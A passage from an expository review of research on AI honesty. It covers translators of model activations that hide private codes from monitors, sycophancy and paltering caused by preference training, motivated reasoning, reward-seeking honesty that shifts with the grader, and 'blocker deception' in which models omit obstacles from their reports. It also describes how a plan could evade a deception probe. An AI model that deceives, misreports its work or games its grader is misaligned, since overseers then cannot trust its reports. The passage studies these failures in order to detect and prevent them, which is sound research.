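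The results come from one fairly old model and a small set of training documents. The Claude Opus 4.6 translator made far more accurate claims than either of these translators, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

### Codes and independent reconstructors

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that a reconstruction score can't rule out misleading language of this kind. Let m be any rule that consistently swaps some descriptions for others without merging any. If the verbalizer applies m to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses m before reading, then

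$$\mathrm{AR}\big(m^{-1}(m(z))\big)=\mathrm{AR}(z)$$

and every reconstruction score stays the same. A bridge inspector's translator could exchange "the bridge is sound" with "the bridge is cracked" and lose nothing, while a city that took the words at face value would keep the wrong bridges open.

The supervised start and the KL penalty make such a complete exchange unlikely because both keep the verbalizer writing in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, whereas JPEG compression had ruined CycleGAN's hidden signal. The tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but they wouldn't catch a false statement whose meaning the reconstructor has learned to use, because these changes preserve its meaning.

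A reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer provides a better test. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used one in artificial scenarios where the true content of every activation was known. All five ordinary training runs developed private codes, which are false words that the reconstruction depended on. Replacing one of these words with another damaged the original reconstructor's output in 53% to 89% of cases. With an independent reconstructor, the rate fell to between 8% and 23%, but true claims still influenced the output. The false words therefore carried information only for the network that had trained with the verbalizer.

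Released autoencoders can also fail because their descriptions lack detail, even without a private code. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gave monitors a true account of a conversation together with false versions that differed in one or two claims. Each monitor's score was the share of the gap it closed between its performance with shuffled evidence and a perfect ranking. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Google's Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. For Qwen, an independent reconstructor did no worse than the original one, so the answer wasn't hidden in a code. The descriptions were good enough to identify the right conversation but lacked the details that would expose a false account of it.

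Šekrst and Geld argue that this gap follows from the objective, which rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining what the activation does. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and reflecting a decision to soften bad news. If the first half of the description is enough to identify the state, the second half can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. They worry that regulators could still treat such a description as testimony, since Anthropic announced the method by saying that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

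It is still unclear how much the reconstructor relies on specific details. Dingeto changed single claims in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, and only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a noticeable effect. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. A separate experiment on Qwen3.6-27B replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once, which lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style instead lowered it by only 0.072, even though about 90% of the specific details were false. The two findings may be compatible, since a single wrong name makes little difference when the rest of the description points to the right subject, but a full set of names from a different subject changes the overall impression.

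### Changing the reward or the model

The most direct fix is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. In the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an extra reward measured the share of names and numbers in a description that appeared in the original text. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%. The FVE also rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419, so the gain in accuracy did not come at the expense of reconstruction. However, the reward only measures exact matches, so a verbalizer could earn it by copying names from the text while making false statements about them.

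Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the fact-checker for an autoencoder built on Qwen3-8B. It read the original text and several possible continuations, then gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. The total reward became

$$r+c\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

where r is the reconstruction reward and c is 0.0213, chosen so that the fact-checker accounted for about half of the variation in reward. When they applied this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions had become vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The fact-checked one wrote of an academic event, "likely university setting". Applying the extra reward only for a final 50 iterations made the claims much more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness, though the descriptions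 became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

The fact-checker can compare a claim with the text, but it can't check claims about the model's inner state, which are where auditors most need help. Under its instructions, such claims earn no credit and no penalty. This training might make a verbalizer more careful in general, but the reward doesn't require it to be truthful about what the model believes. If developers did ask the fact-checker to judge those claims, they would be rewarding whatever it found convincing, and the verbalizer could become like a human simulator, except that it would simulate a language model instead of a human.

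*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes another method, Flow-NLA. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the usefulness gained from training while limiting the increase in false claims about the text.

Dingeto takes the opposite approach and trains the model instead of its translator. The method, called RECAP, adds simple readouts to the model during training and penalises the model when they can't recover chosen facts:

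$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{readout}}$$

Here w is the weight of the readouts' loss relative to the usual loss for predicting text. The readouts learn from facts about the text, such as whether a certain word occurred recently, so there is no closed loop. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, training with 64 such words raised the prediction loss by 0.010, which was indistinguishable from zero. When a new verbalizer named a word, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without this training.

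The larger benefit was a check that didn't depend on the descriptions. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. A new probe on the model's activations still separated true words from lies with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

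RECAP protects only the facts that developers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than one on an ordinary model. The protection also wore off within a few hundred steps of further training without the readouts. The method ensures only that the model stores a fact, not that it uses the fact in its decisions.

Dingeto tried to make a model easier to read by training it to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. Afterward, even newly trained probes could recover less from the activations. The reconstructions had left some facts out, and training erased those facts from the model too.

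Running the original training for longer doesn't reliably fix this either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 iterations, and all of them improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at indicating how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when the author of a passage had lived, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that these facts contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so other information gradually crowds them out of the limited space.

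In another of their tests, an auditor had to tell from the descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. The scores stopped improving after the first 100 iterations, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a reason to doubt this. In two other models, a simple probe could detect from an activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions of those activations never mentioned the hint.

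## What preference training changes in beliefs, reasoning and reports

A model's answers can leave out something its activations contain, as can a translation of those activations. Training on approval may encourage such omissions in the answers, because people may approve of an answer that tells them what they want to hear as well as one that is true. But when a model tells people more of what they want to hear after this training, we can't tell from its answers alone what changed inside it.

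### Three hypotheses about one answer

Suppose developers train the bridge inspector on ratings from city officials who like good news. Before training, it put the chance of damage to a cracked bridge at 30% and reported the crack. After training, it reports the bridge is fine. The training may have changed its beliefs, its reasoning or only its statements.

| What the training changed | Internal estimate of damage | Written reasoning | Report |
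|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 5% | Fits the estimate of 5% | "The bridge is fine" |
| Reasoning | 30% at the start | Stresses the light traffic and plays down the crack | "The bridge is fine" |
| Statements | 30% throughout | Weighs the crack fairly, or is missing | "The bridge is fine" |

Preference training could change a model's beliefs (a tilt) or only its statements (a misreport). Researchers can tell these apart by comparing the model's internal estimate with the facts and with its report. Slanted reasoning requires a further test, in which researchers replace the slanted argument with a fair one and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model had probably already settled on the answer and written the argument to suit it.

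A model's beliefs are hard to estimate. Researchers can read the probability that the model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question, ask it for a percentage, or train a probe on its activations. The first two are outputs of the trained model, so training can distort them, as it can anything else the model writes.

Confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six chat models a question with a possible answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. A belief about a fact shouldn't depend on who stated it, so these confidence scores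 measure something besides belief.

Probes have a similar weakness, because the direction they find can depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that also asked the model to judge correctness. In the early and middle layers, the two kinds of probe used very different directions, which were almost perpendicular for factual questions. If a probe works before training but fails afterwards, a change in the prompt may therefore be the cause. A single reading is weak evidence of belief, but a change in the reading is more informative if the question and format stay the same and the measure was never used as a reward.

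### A shopping assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured models' beliefs and claims before and after preference training. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for truth. Their main experiment uses 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G.

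The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the question open. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to get the feature at the lowest price, which makes a false "yes" tempting.

They tested two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. To measure claims, they had another language model classify each reply by whether it described the feature as present, absent or uncertain. To measure beliefs, they asked the tested model a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of each answer. The table shows Llama-3-8b's claims.

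| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature | Expressed uncertainty | Denied the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not known | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Positive claims became more common in every row, and the model less often denied features that products really had. If it had only become careless, those denials would have become more common too. The training therefore pushed the errors in the direction that customers like.

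The increase was largest, at 64 percentage points, when the truth was unknown, compared with 56 when the model knew the feature was absent. The odds of a positive claim rose by a factor of about 21 in the unknown cases, 16 in the negative ones and 6 in the positive ones. The exponential form with a fixed utility would give the same factor in all three. Liang and colleagues found that the difference between the unknown and negative cases was statistically significant. The model was evidently a little more restrained when it knew a product lacked the feature, but it still claimed the feature about two times in three.

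### An index of indifference to truth

To compare claims with beliefs, the researchers defined a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. Because r is the correlation between claims and beliefs, the index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when they are unrelated. A model that always stated the opposite of its belief would also have an index near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

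Suppose an assistant puts the chances that four products have a feature at 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it claims the feature for the first two and denies it for the others, the index is 0.01. If it also claims the feature for the third, the index rises to 0.35. If it claims the feature for only the first and last, the index is 1.

Preference training raised the index by 0.285. Cramér's V, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly the claims depended on the information the assistant had received, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The models also made more positive claims at the same level of belief, especially when that belief was low.

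These results support the hypothesis that training mainly changed the models' statements. If their beliefs had become as optimistic as their statements, the two would still have agreed and the index would have stayed low. Liang and colleagues likewise conclude that the models became uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

The measure of belief is itself an answer from the trained model, so a probe would give stronger evidence. The satisfaction ratings presumably didn't cover that answer format, so the answer is more trustworthy than the sales talk, but it isn't independent of the training. The index also can't distinguish an assistant that ignores its beliefs from one with a low threshold for saying "yes". In the example with an index of 0.35, the assistant's answers still depend on its beliefs, but it says "yes" to anything it considers more than about 15% likely.

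Comparing claims with beliefs also misses statements that are true but misleading, which the researchers call paltering. For instance, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. In the shopping scenarios, paltering increased by 57.8% after training, more than any other form of bullshit they counted. The estimated loss to the customer from a paltering reply also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale.

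On two other benchmarks, one covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and one on political questions, the same forms of bullshit increased by only about 4% to 10%, so the shopping result may not carry over to other settings. The counts are also rough, because people who labelled a sample of replies often disagreed about what qualified as bullshit.

### Arguments that follow the reward

When Liang and colleagues had several commercial and open models reason before answering, paltering and empty rhetoric consistently increased. The reasoning itself may be biased towards a preferred conclusion, and Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how training can cause this bias in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*.

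They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to write out its thoughts and then answer, in five settings:

- **HarmBench:** the reward favoured complying with harmful requests.
- **Safe and Risky:** the model recommended either a guaranteed middling outcome or a gamble. One version earned its reward for the safe choice and another for the gamble.
- **Now and Later:** the model recommended either an immediate benefit or a larger delayed one, again with one version rewarded for each.

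In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest. The score depended on the answer and on correct formatting, but not on the quality of the reasoning. Howe and Carroll then tested the models on new examples whose prompts included a "constitution", a set of principles opposite to the trained behaviour. For instance, a model rewarded for favouring immediate benefits now had instructions to favour long-term value.

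As training went on, the models followed these instructions less often and used more motivated reasoning, working towards conclusions fixed in advance. In one case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended a smaller, immediate reward. It misread a principle about being helpful and dismissed the larger reward, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

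A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the reasoning from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated. To check these grades, one of the researchers graded 50 examples from a late stage of training in one setting. The two grades matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they put the boundary. The agreement is good, but it comes from a single human rater who knew what the study was about. Motivated reasoning can also persuade a weak reviewer to approve an answer it would otherwise reject.

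The best evidence that the reward caused the slant comes from training Llama in opposite directions. When told to take risks, the version rewarded for caution found reasons to be cautious, and when told to be safe, the version rewarded for gambling found reasons to gamble. The slant reversed with the reward, which is the result the test for a tilt is meant to detect. If questions about risk were simply hard to argue about, or if Llama had been cautious to begin with, the two versions should have made similar mistakes, since they started from the same model and saw the same kind of choices. A general loss of the ability to follow instructions also wouldn't explain why each version erred towards its own reward.

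Outside HarmBench, the prompt made such arguments easier to produce by asking the model which answer it thought was correct before it worked through the constitution, which invites it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the constitution rigorously, they complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell during training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, with about 60 test examples. They also doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its later instructions.

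The experiment shows that reward can bias the arguments models write, but it doesn't show what the models believed while writing them. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can describe its reasoning accurately even if that reasoning is biased. Their tasks can be answered without written reasoning, so the models could also have chosen the rewarded option first and then written an argument for it, which would make the argument part of the report.

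One way to investigate this is to track which answer a model favours as it reasons. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied reasoning models that had received a wrong suggestion from a user, and used the activations at the end of each sentence to predict how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's. These predictions explained 74% of the variation in the best case and 48% in the smallest model. Researchers could apply the method before and after preference training to see whether the model favours an answer from the start or comes to favour it as it reasons.

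### Honesty that depends on the grader

Larger models can also represent the process that rewards them. In one example from OpenAI, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking and introduces a way to measure it.

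They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as research papers and news articles. One set describes an automated grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, and an opposing authority that prefers ordinary loops. The authority might be the user or OpenAI's leadership. The other set reverses both preferences. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

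where f is the feature, here list comprehensions, G_f means that the grader prefers it, and D_¬f means that the opposing authority prefers its opposite. Each rate is how often the copy's code has the feature. If one copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The opposing authority is meant to rule out other explanations. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might write list comprehensions because it assumed that users wanted them too, or just because the documents had mentioned them. When the two preferences conflict, the model has to choose between them.

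Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities stayed small, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. In another, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved much alike early in training, but late in training their honesty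 depended heavily on what they believed the grader rewarded.

The researchers tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards, and this version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Other versions, trained to please one particular authority, had their largest gaps in favour of that authority on a set of short coding tasks.

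This supports a specific form of the statement hypothesis. The facts of the task are the same for both copies, but they have learned different things about the grader and its rival, and one is more honest. Like the human simulator, such a model fits its output to its judge. It could also do well on an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty. However, the o3 versions had not yet had safety training, so the results don't show how strong the tendency is in models that people use.

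Released models still misreport their work. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". However, the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so they were not less honest in every respect. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the failures. This suggests that the models can often notice and report an obstacle but don't do so by default, although it doesn't show that reward training taught them to omit it.

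### When agreement is a revised answer

Some answers that look like flattery may reflect a real change in what the model believes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed such claims from many sources besides the user, and an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool influenced their answers more than the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models more often chose the source's answer.

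The researchers also varied the audience. In one version, the user would see the answer and could respond, while in the other, only an independent grader would see it. If the models were just humouring the user, they should have been more accurate when only the grader would see the answer, but the audience made little difference to their accuracy. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers.

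This counts against the idea that all sycophancy consists of saying something false for the user's benefit. It doesn't contradict the work on reward-seeking, because Shapira and colleagues changed who would see the answer and told the models in both versions that their score depended only on factual correctness. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed would earn a reward. They did this with training documents because, they warn, models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt.

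Treating sycophancy as excessive trust also reveals a drawback of suppressing it. A model that seems more honest because it resists users may just be less likely to accept suggestions from anyone. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though half of these suggestions were correct.

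*BrokenMath* (2025) checked belief in a different way. It gave models false mathematical statements to prove, then asked one of them, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite. The model tried to disprove the false statement in 97.7% of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that the earlier attempts to prove it were sycophantic. The result shows that the model didn't firmly believe the false statements, but not that it knew they were false, because a model with no opinion would also try to prove whatever it was asked to.

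### Whether truth directions survive

A model's internal representation of whether simple factual statements are true largely survives preference training, as we would expect if the training changed only what the model says. Du and colleagues trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version. On six sets of statements, the probes were 81% to 99% accurate, always within four percentage points of probes trained on the chat version itself. Adding the base model's truth direction to the chat model's activations also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as well as adding the chat model's own direction did.

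The results differ when a user wants a particular answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured another answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was only 0.62 and 0.59, not far above chance.

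A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study, including sycophancy, worked well on each, so the information had not disappeared. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in the model's representation, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Developers who monitor a model with a probe for factual errors could therefore miss the lies that approval encourages.

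They label answers on the assumption that a model's first answer remains its true belief. But the experiments on audiences suggest that the model might revise its view after reading the expert's note. If it does, the new answer is mistaken but sincere, and a lie detector should not flag it. The probe that works on every kind of lie doesn't settle whether the model revised its view, because it may partly detect that the answer has changed.

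Both studies compare base models with finished chat models. The chat models were trained on example conversations as well as preferences, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reward.

### Whether calibration survives

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model's average confidence in a group is 80% but only 60% of those answers are right, the gap is 0.2.

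Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six open models on questions from 57 subjects. From base to chat, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in calibration error remained when the researchers gave the chat models the same plain prompts as the base models, so the conversation format accounted for only a small part of it. Calibration was also worse in every chat model when the researchers asked directly for its confidence, whether as a percentage, in words or as a judgement of "true" or "false".

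*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. Unlike the log score, a reward for correct answers does not train a model to match its probabilities to the true frequencies. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, always giving the first earns the most reward, so the model's probability for it can approach 100%.

This distorts the probabilities of answers without favouring good news. An overconfident inspector would be too sure of the verdict whether it was that a bridge was sound or that it was damaged. A calibration test with general knowledge questions can't detect a preference for pleasant outcomes, because none of the answers is more pleasant than the others. A sharper answer probability also doesn't prove that the underlying belief has changed. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which help regulate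 a model's confidence, but found them much the same in the base and chat versions.

The design of the reward determines when a model scores better by guessing than by admitting uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which favours guessing. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards. The ordinary one gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, which is more than the −1 for admitting uncertainty whenever p is above zero. The new reward gave 0 for admitting uncertainty, so guessing scores better on average only when p is above 50%.

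Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with each reward and tested it on four sets of factual questions without access to documents. Under the ordinary reward, the model stopped admitting uncertainty altogether and gave false answers 63% of the time on average, up from 53% before training. Under the new reward, false answers fell to 21%, while correct answers fell only from 32% to 31%. Reward training can therefore make a model's reports more honest about what it doesn't know, but this reward requires somebody who can check the answers.

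## Separating the training of beliefs from the training of values

When nobody can check a system's answers, developers could try to keep the value signal away from its beliefs. Under this separation principle, they train the beliefs only to predict what happens, and they train values on top of those beliefs, with no gradient passing from the values back to the beliefs.

Write θ for the weights that produce the beliefs b, and φ for the weights that turn beliefs into a value. The principle then amounts to two update rules:

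$$\Delta\theta\propto-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pred}}(b_\theta),\qquad \Delta\phi\propto-\nabla_\phi L_{\text{value}}\big(\phi,\mathrm{sg}(b_\theta)\big)$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient, which passes the beliefs forward unchanged but treats them as fixed numbers when training computes the gradient.

Suppose the bridge inspector gives damage a 30% chance and a severity of 100, so it values the bridge at −30. Officials who like good news train that value towards −5. The inspector could reach −5 by lowering its belief to 5% or by lowering the severity to about 17. Ordinary training changes both numbers, but with a squared error and equal step sizes, almost all of the first step's effect on the value comes from the change in belief. With the stop-gradient, only the severity changes, so the inspector treats damage as less serious but still gives it a 30% chance.

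The argument for training beliefs separately from values is that training beliefs only on a proper scoring rule doesn't bias them towards good news. This assumes that beliefs and values can occupy separate parts of a system, that prediction alone yields representations good enough to act on, and that values can influence beliefs only through a gradient. All three assumptions are open to objections.

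### Byrnes's design

Byrnes thinks the human brain roughly follows the separation principle. His essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent whose world model and desires are separate structures. A simple learning rule compares how much the agent desires a situation with the reward it receives. If the agent gave the situation 10 points and the reward is −5, the rule lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The world model instead learns by predicting sensory input. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes gives the example of opening a wallet hoping it is full of cash. When it isn't, the world model updates to fit the facts, even though they are unwelcome.

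In 2026, he applied this design to the dispute over training on model internals. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that some human rewards depend on a reading of the brain's own world model. That looks like a closed loop. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he argues that "the loop doesn't close", because reward doesn't directly change the beliefs from which it is computed. As a simplified model, he treats desire as a learned linear function of beliefs:

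$$D=w\cdot b$$

Here b is the list of activations that represents a thought or plan, and D is how desirable that thought or plan is. Reward changes the weights w, while only prediction errors change how the brain computes b. A frozen copy also protects a reading from reward, but unlike the beliefs in this design, it can't improve by learning anything new.

Byrnes corrected this account in a footnote dated 13 February 2026. Suppose an agent can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off a deception probe and one that doesn't. No prediction error creates the undetected plan or pushes the agent towards it. But if the agent happens to try it and avoids the penalty, reward will make the agent choose it more often. For example, if the agent initially chooses the undetected plan 1% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that choice by e (about 2.7), the agent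 will choose it 60% of the time after five rounds, even though its beliefs haven't changed. Byrnes adds that reward for partial steps could also gradually lead an agent to such a plan. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than training a language model directly against a probe, because reward can't reshape the learned structure of the beliefs.

His own account of the brain also complicates the separation. People's world models learn to predict their feelings about things, along with other data, so those feelings help to shape their concepts. Words such as "pest" and "roadblock" describe things partly by how unwelcome they are. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may decide that Scientology isn't really a religion. Using such feelings as evidence is sometimes reasonable, since a company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres too. A stop-gradient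 wouldn't remove the influence of feelings on concepts, because that influence enters through the prediction loss.

### Confining value gradients in a language model

Language models don't have separate structures for beliefs and desires. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested approximating them by applying updates from interpretability-based rewards only to "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs". The method would be gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed to control which parts of a network learn from which data. It replaces a layer's activations h with

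$$\tilde h=m\odot h+(1-m)\odot\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

where m is a list of numbers called a mask, usually zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. With h = (2, 5) and m = (1, 0), the next layer still receives (2, 5), but the gradient passes back only through the first entry. A developer could let every gradient through on prediction examples and block the belief entries on reward examples. Since each layer feeds many later ones, the masks would have to close every path from the reward to the weights behind the beliefs.

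In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They also trained a new decoder on each half without letting either decoder affect the encoding. The decoder for the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

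Blocking gradients may not be enough to achieve this, because a part of a network that never receives a gradient for some task can still carry information about it. A network trained only on one set of digits could also encode the other set well enough to allow accurate reconstruction. In the routing experiment, the researchers added a penalty on large activations to encourage the halves to specialise.

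Another experiment comes closer to separating desires. An agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond, which the researchers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they didn't want it to reach. The reward distinguished the two only in some episodes. In those episodes, the researchers routed each update to one of two modules, depending on whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost. When they then used only the diamond module, the agent headed towards diamonds even where the reward didn't distinguish the squares. With labels for 5% of squares, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

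However, each module received the full state of the grid and could form its own representation of where everything was, so the experiment separated the goals from each other but did not separate goals from beliefs. It may be harder to separate the belief that a bridge is dangerous from the tendency to avoid it, because both depend on recognising danger.

Routing also spreads beyond the examples that developers choose. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single activation in a language model, that activation also became associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". This could help developers who can label only a few examples of a desire, but a region meant for desires might also absorb related facts. The method's results depend heavily on the choice of data, region and mask, and it made the language models somewhat worse at other text.

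The commenter who proposed routing acknowledged that it isn't clear whether any parameters encode only desires, or how to create such parameters without making a model less capable. Developers might have to impose the division from the start of training. Another commenter doubted that even the brain has a separate system for desires as complex as caring about other people's mental states.

### World models trained without reward

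Beliefs and values are easier to train separately when the world model is its own network. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, trained world models for simulated robots before choosing a task. Several networks predicted what would happen next, and the exploration policy steered the robot toward situations where their predictions differed. Their method, WAKER, also collected more data in environments where it estimated that the world model's errors were largest. Afterwards, they added rewards for a task to the stored data and trained a policy entirely inside the world model.

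They prove that this can work for any reward between 0 and 1. Under assumptions that include perfect planning inside the model,

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

Regret is the reward lost by planning with the learned model instead of the true one, and γ is the discount factor. The error ε is the largest gap between the model's probability for any event and the true probability, averaged over situations chosen to expose the model's worst mistakes. The bound doesn't depend on the reward, so a sufficiently accurate model can be used to plan for any goal. But the bound is very loose. With γ at 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 in total and the multiplier is 360, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 2.8%.

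In practice, the results depended heavily on how the robots collected their data. The table gives average scores in the worst 10 of 100 random environments for two tasks, sorting coloured blocks and walking over rough ground.

| How the data were collected | Sorting blocks | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| WAKER, seeking disagreement | 0.71 | 818 |
| Environments chosen evenly, seeking disagreement | 0.40 | 749 |
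| WAKER, exploring at random | 0.01 | 244 |

Training for prediction therefore produced representations useful for tasks nobody had specified in advance, but only with good exploration. The main comparisons were all between methods that trained the world model without reward, so they don't show how much separation reduces performance. A model trained only to predict still uses capacity on details that are irrelevant to any decision, an inefficiency that value equivalence avoids. Nuijten and de Vries's planner later kept part of this separation by fixing the transition probabilities.

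### A predictor without goals

Language models raise a further difficulty, because the text they learn to predict already contains people's goals, flattery and lies. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, therefore propose a system called Scientist AI that would explain what people write instead of imitating it. One part, the world model, generates theories that might explain the data. The other, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories. Each theory's weight follows Bayes' rule:

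$$P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{theory})\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{theory})$$

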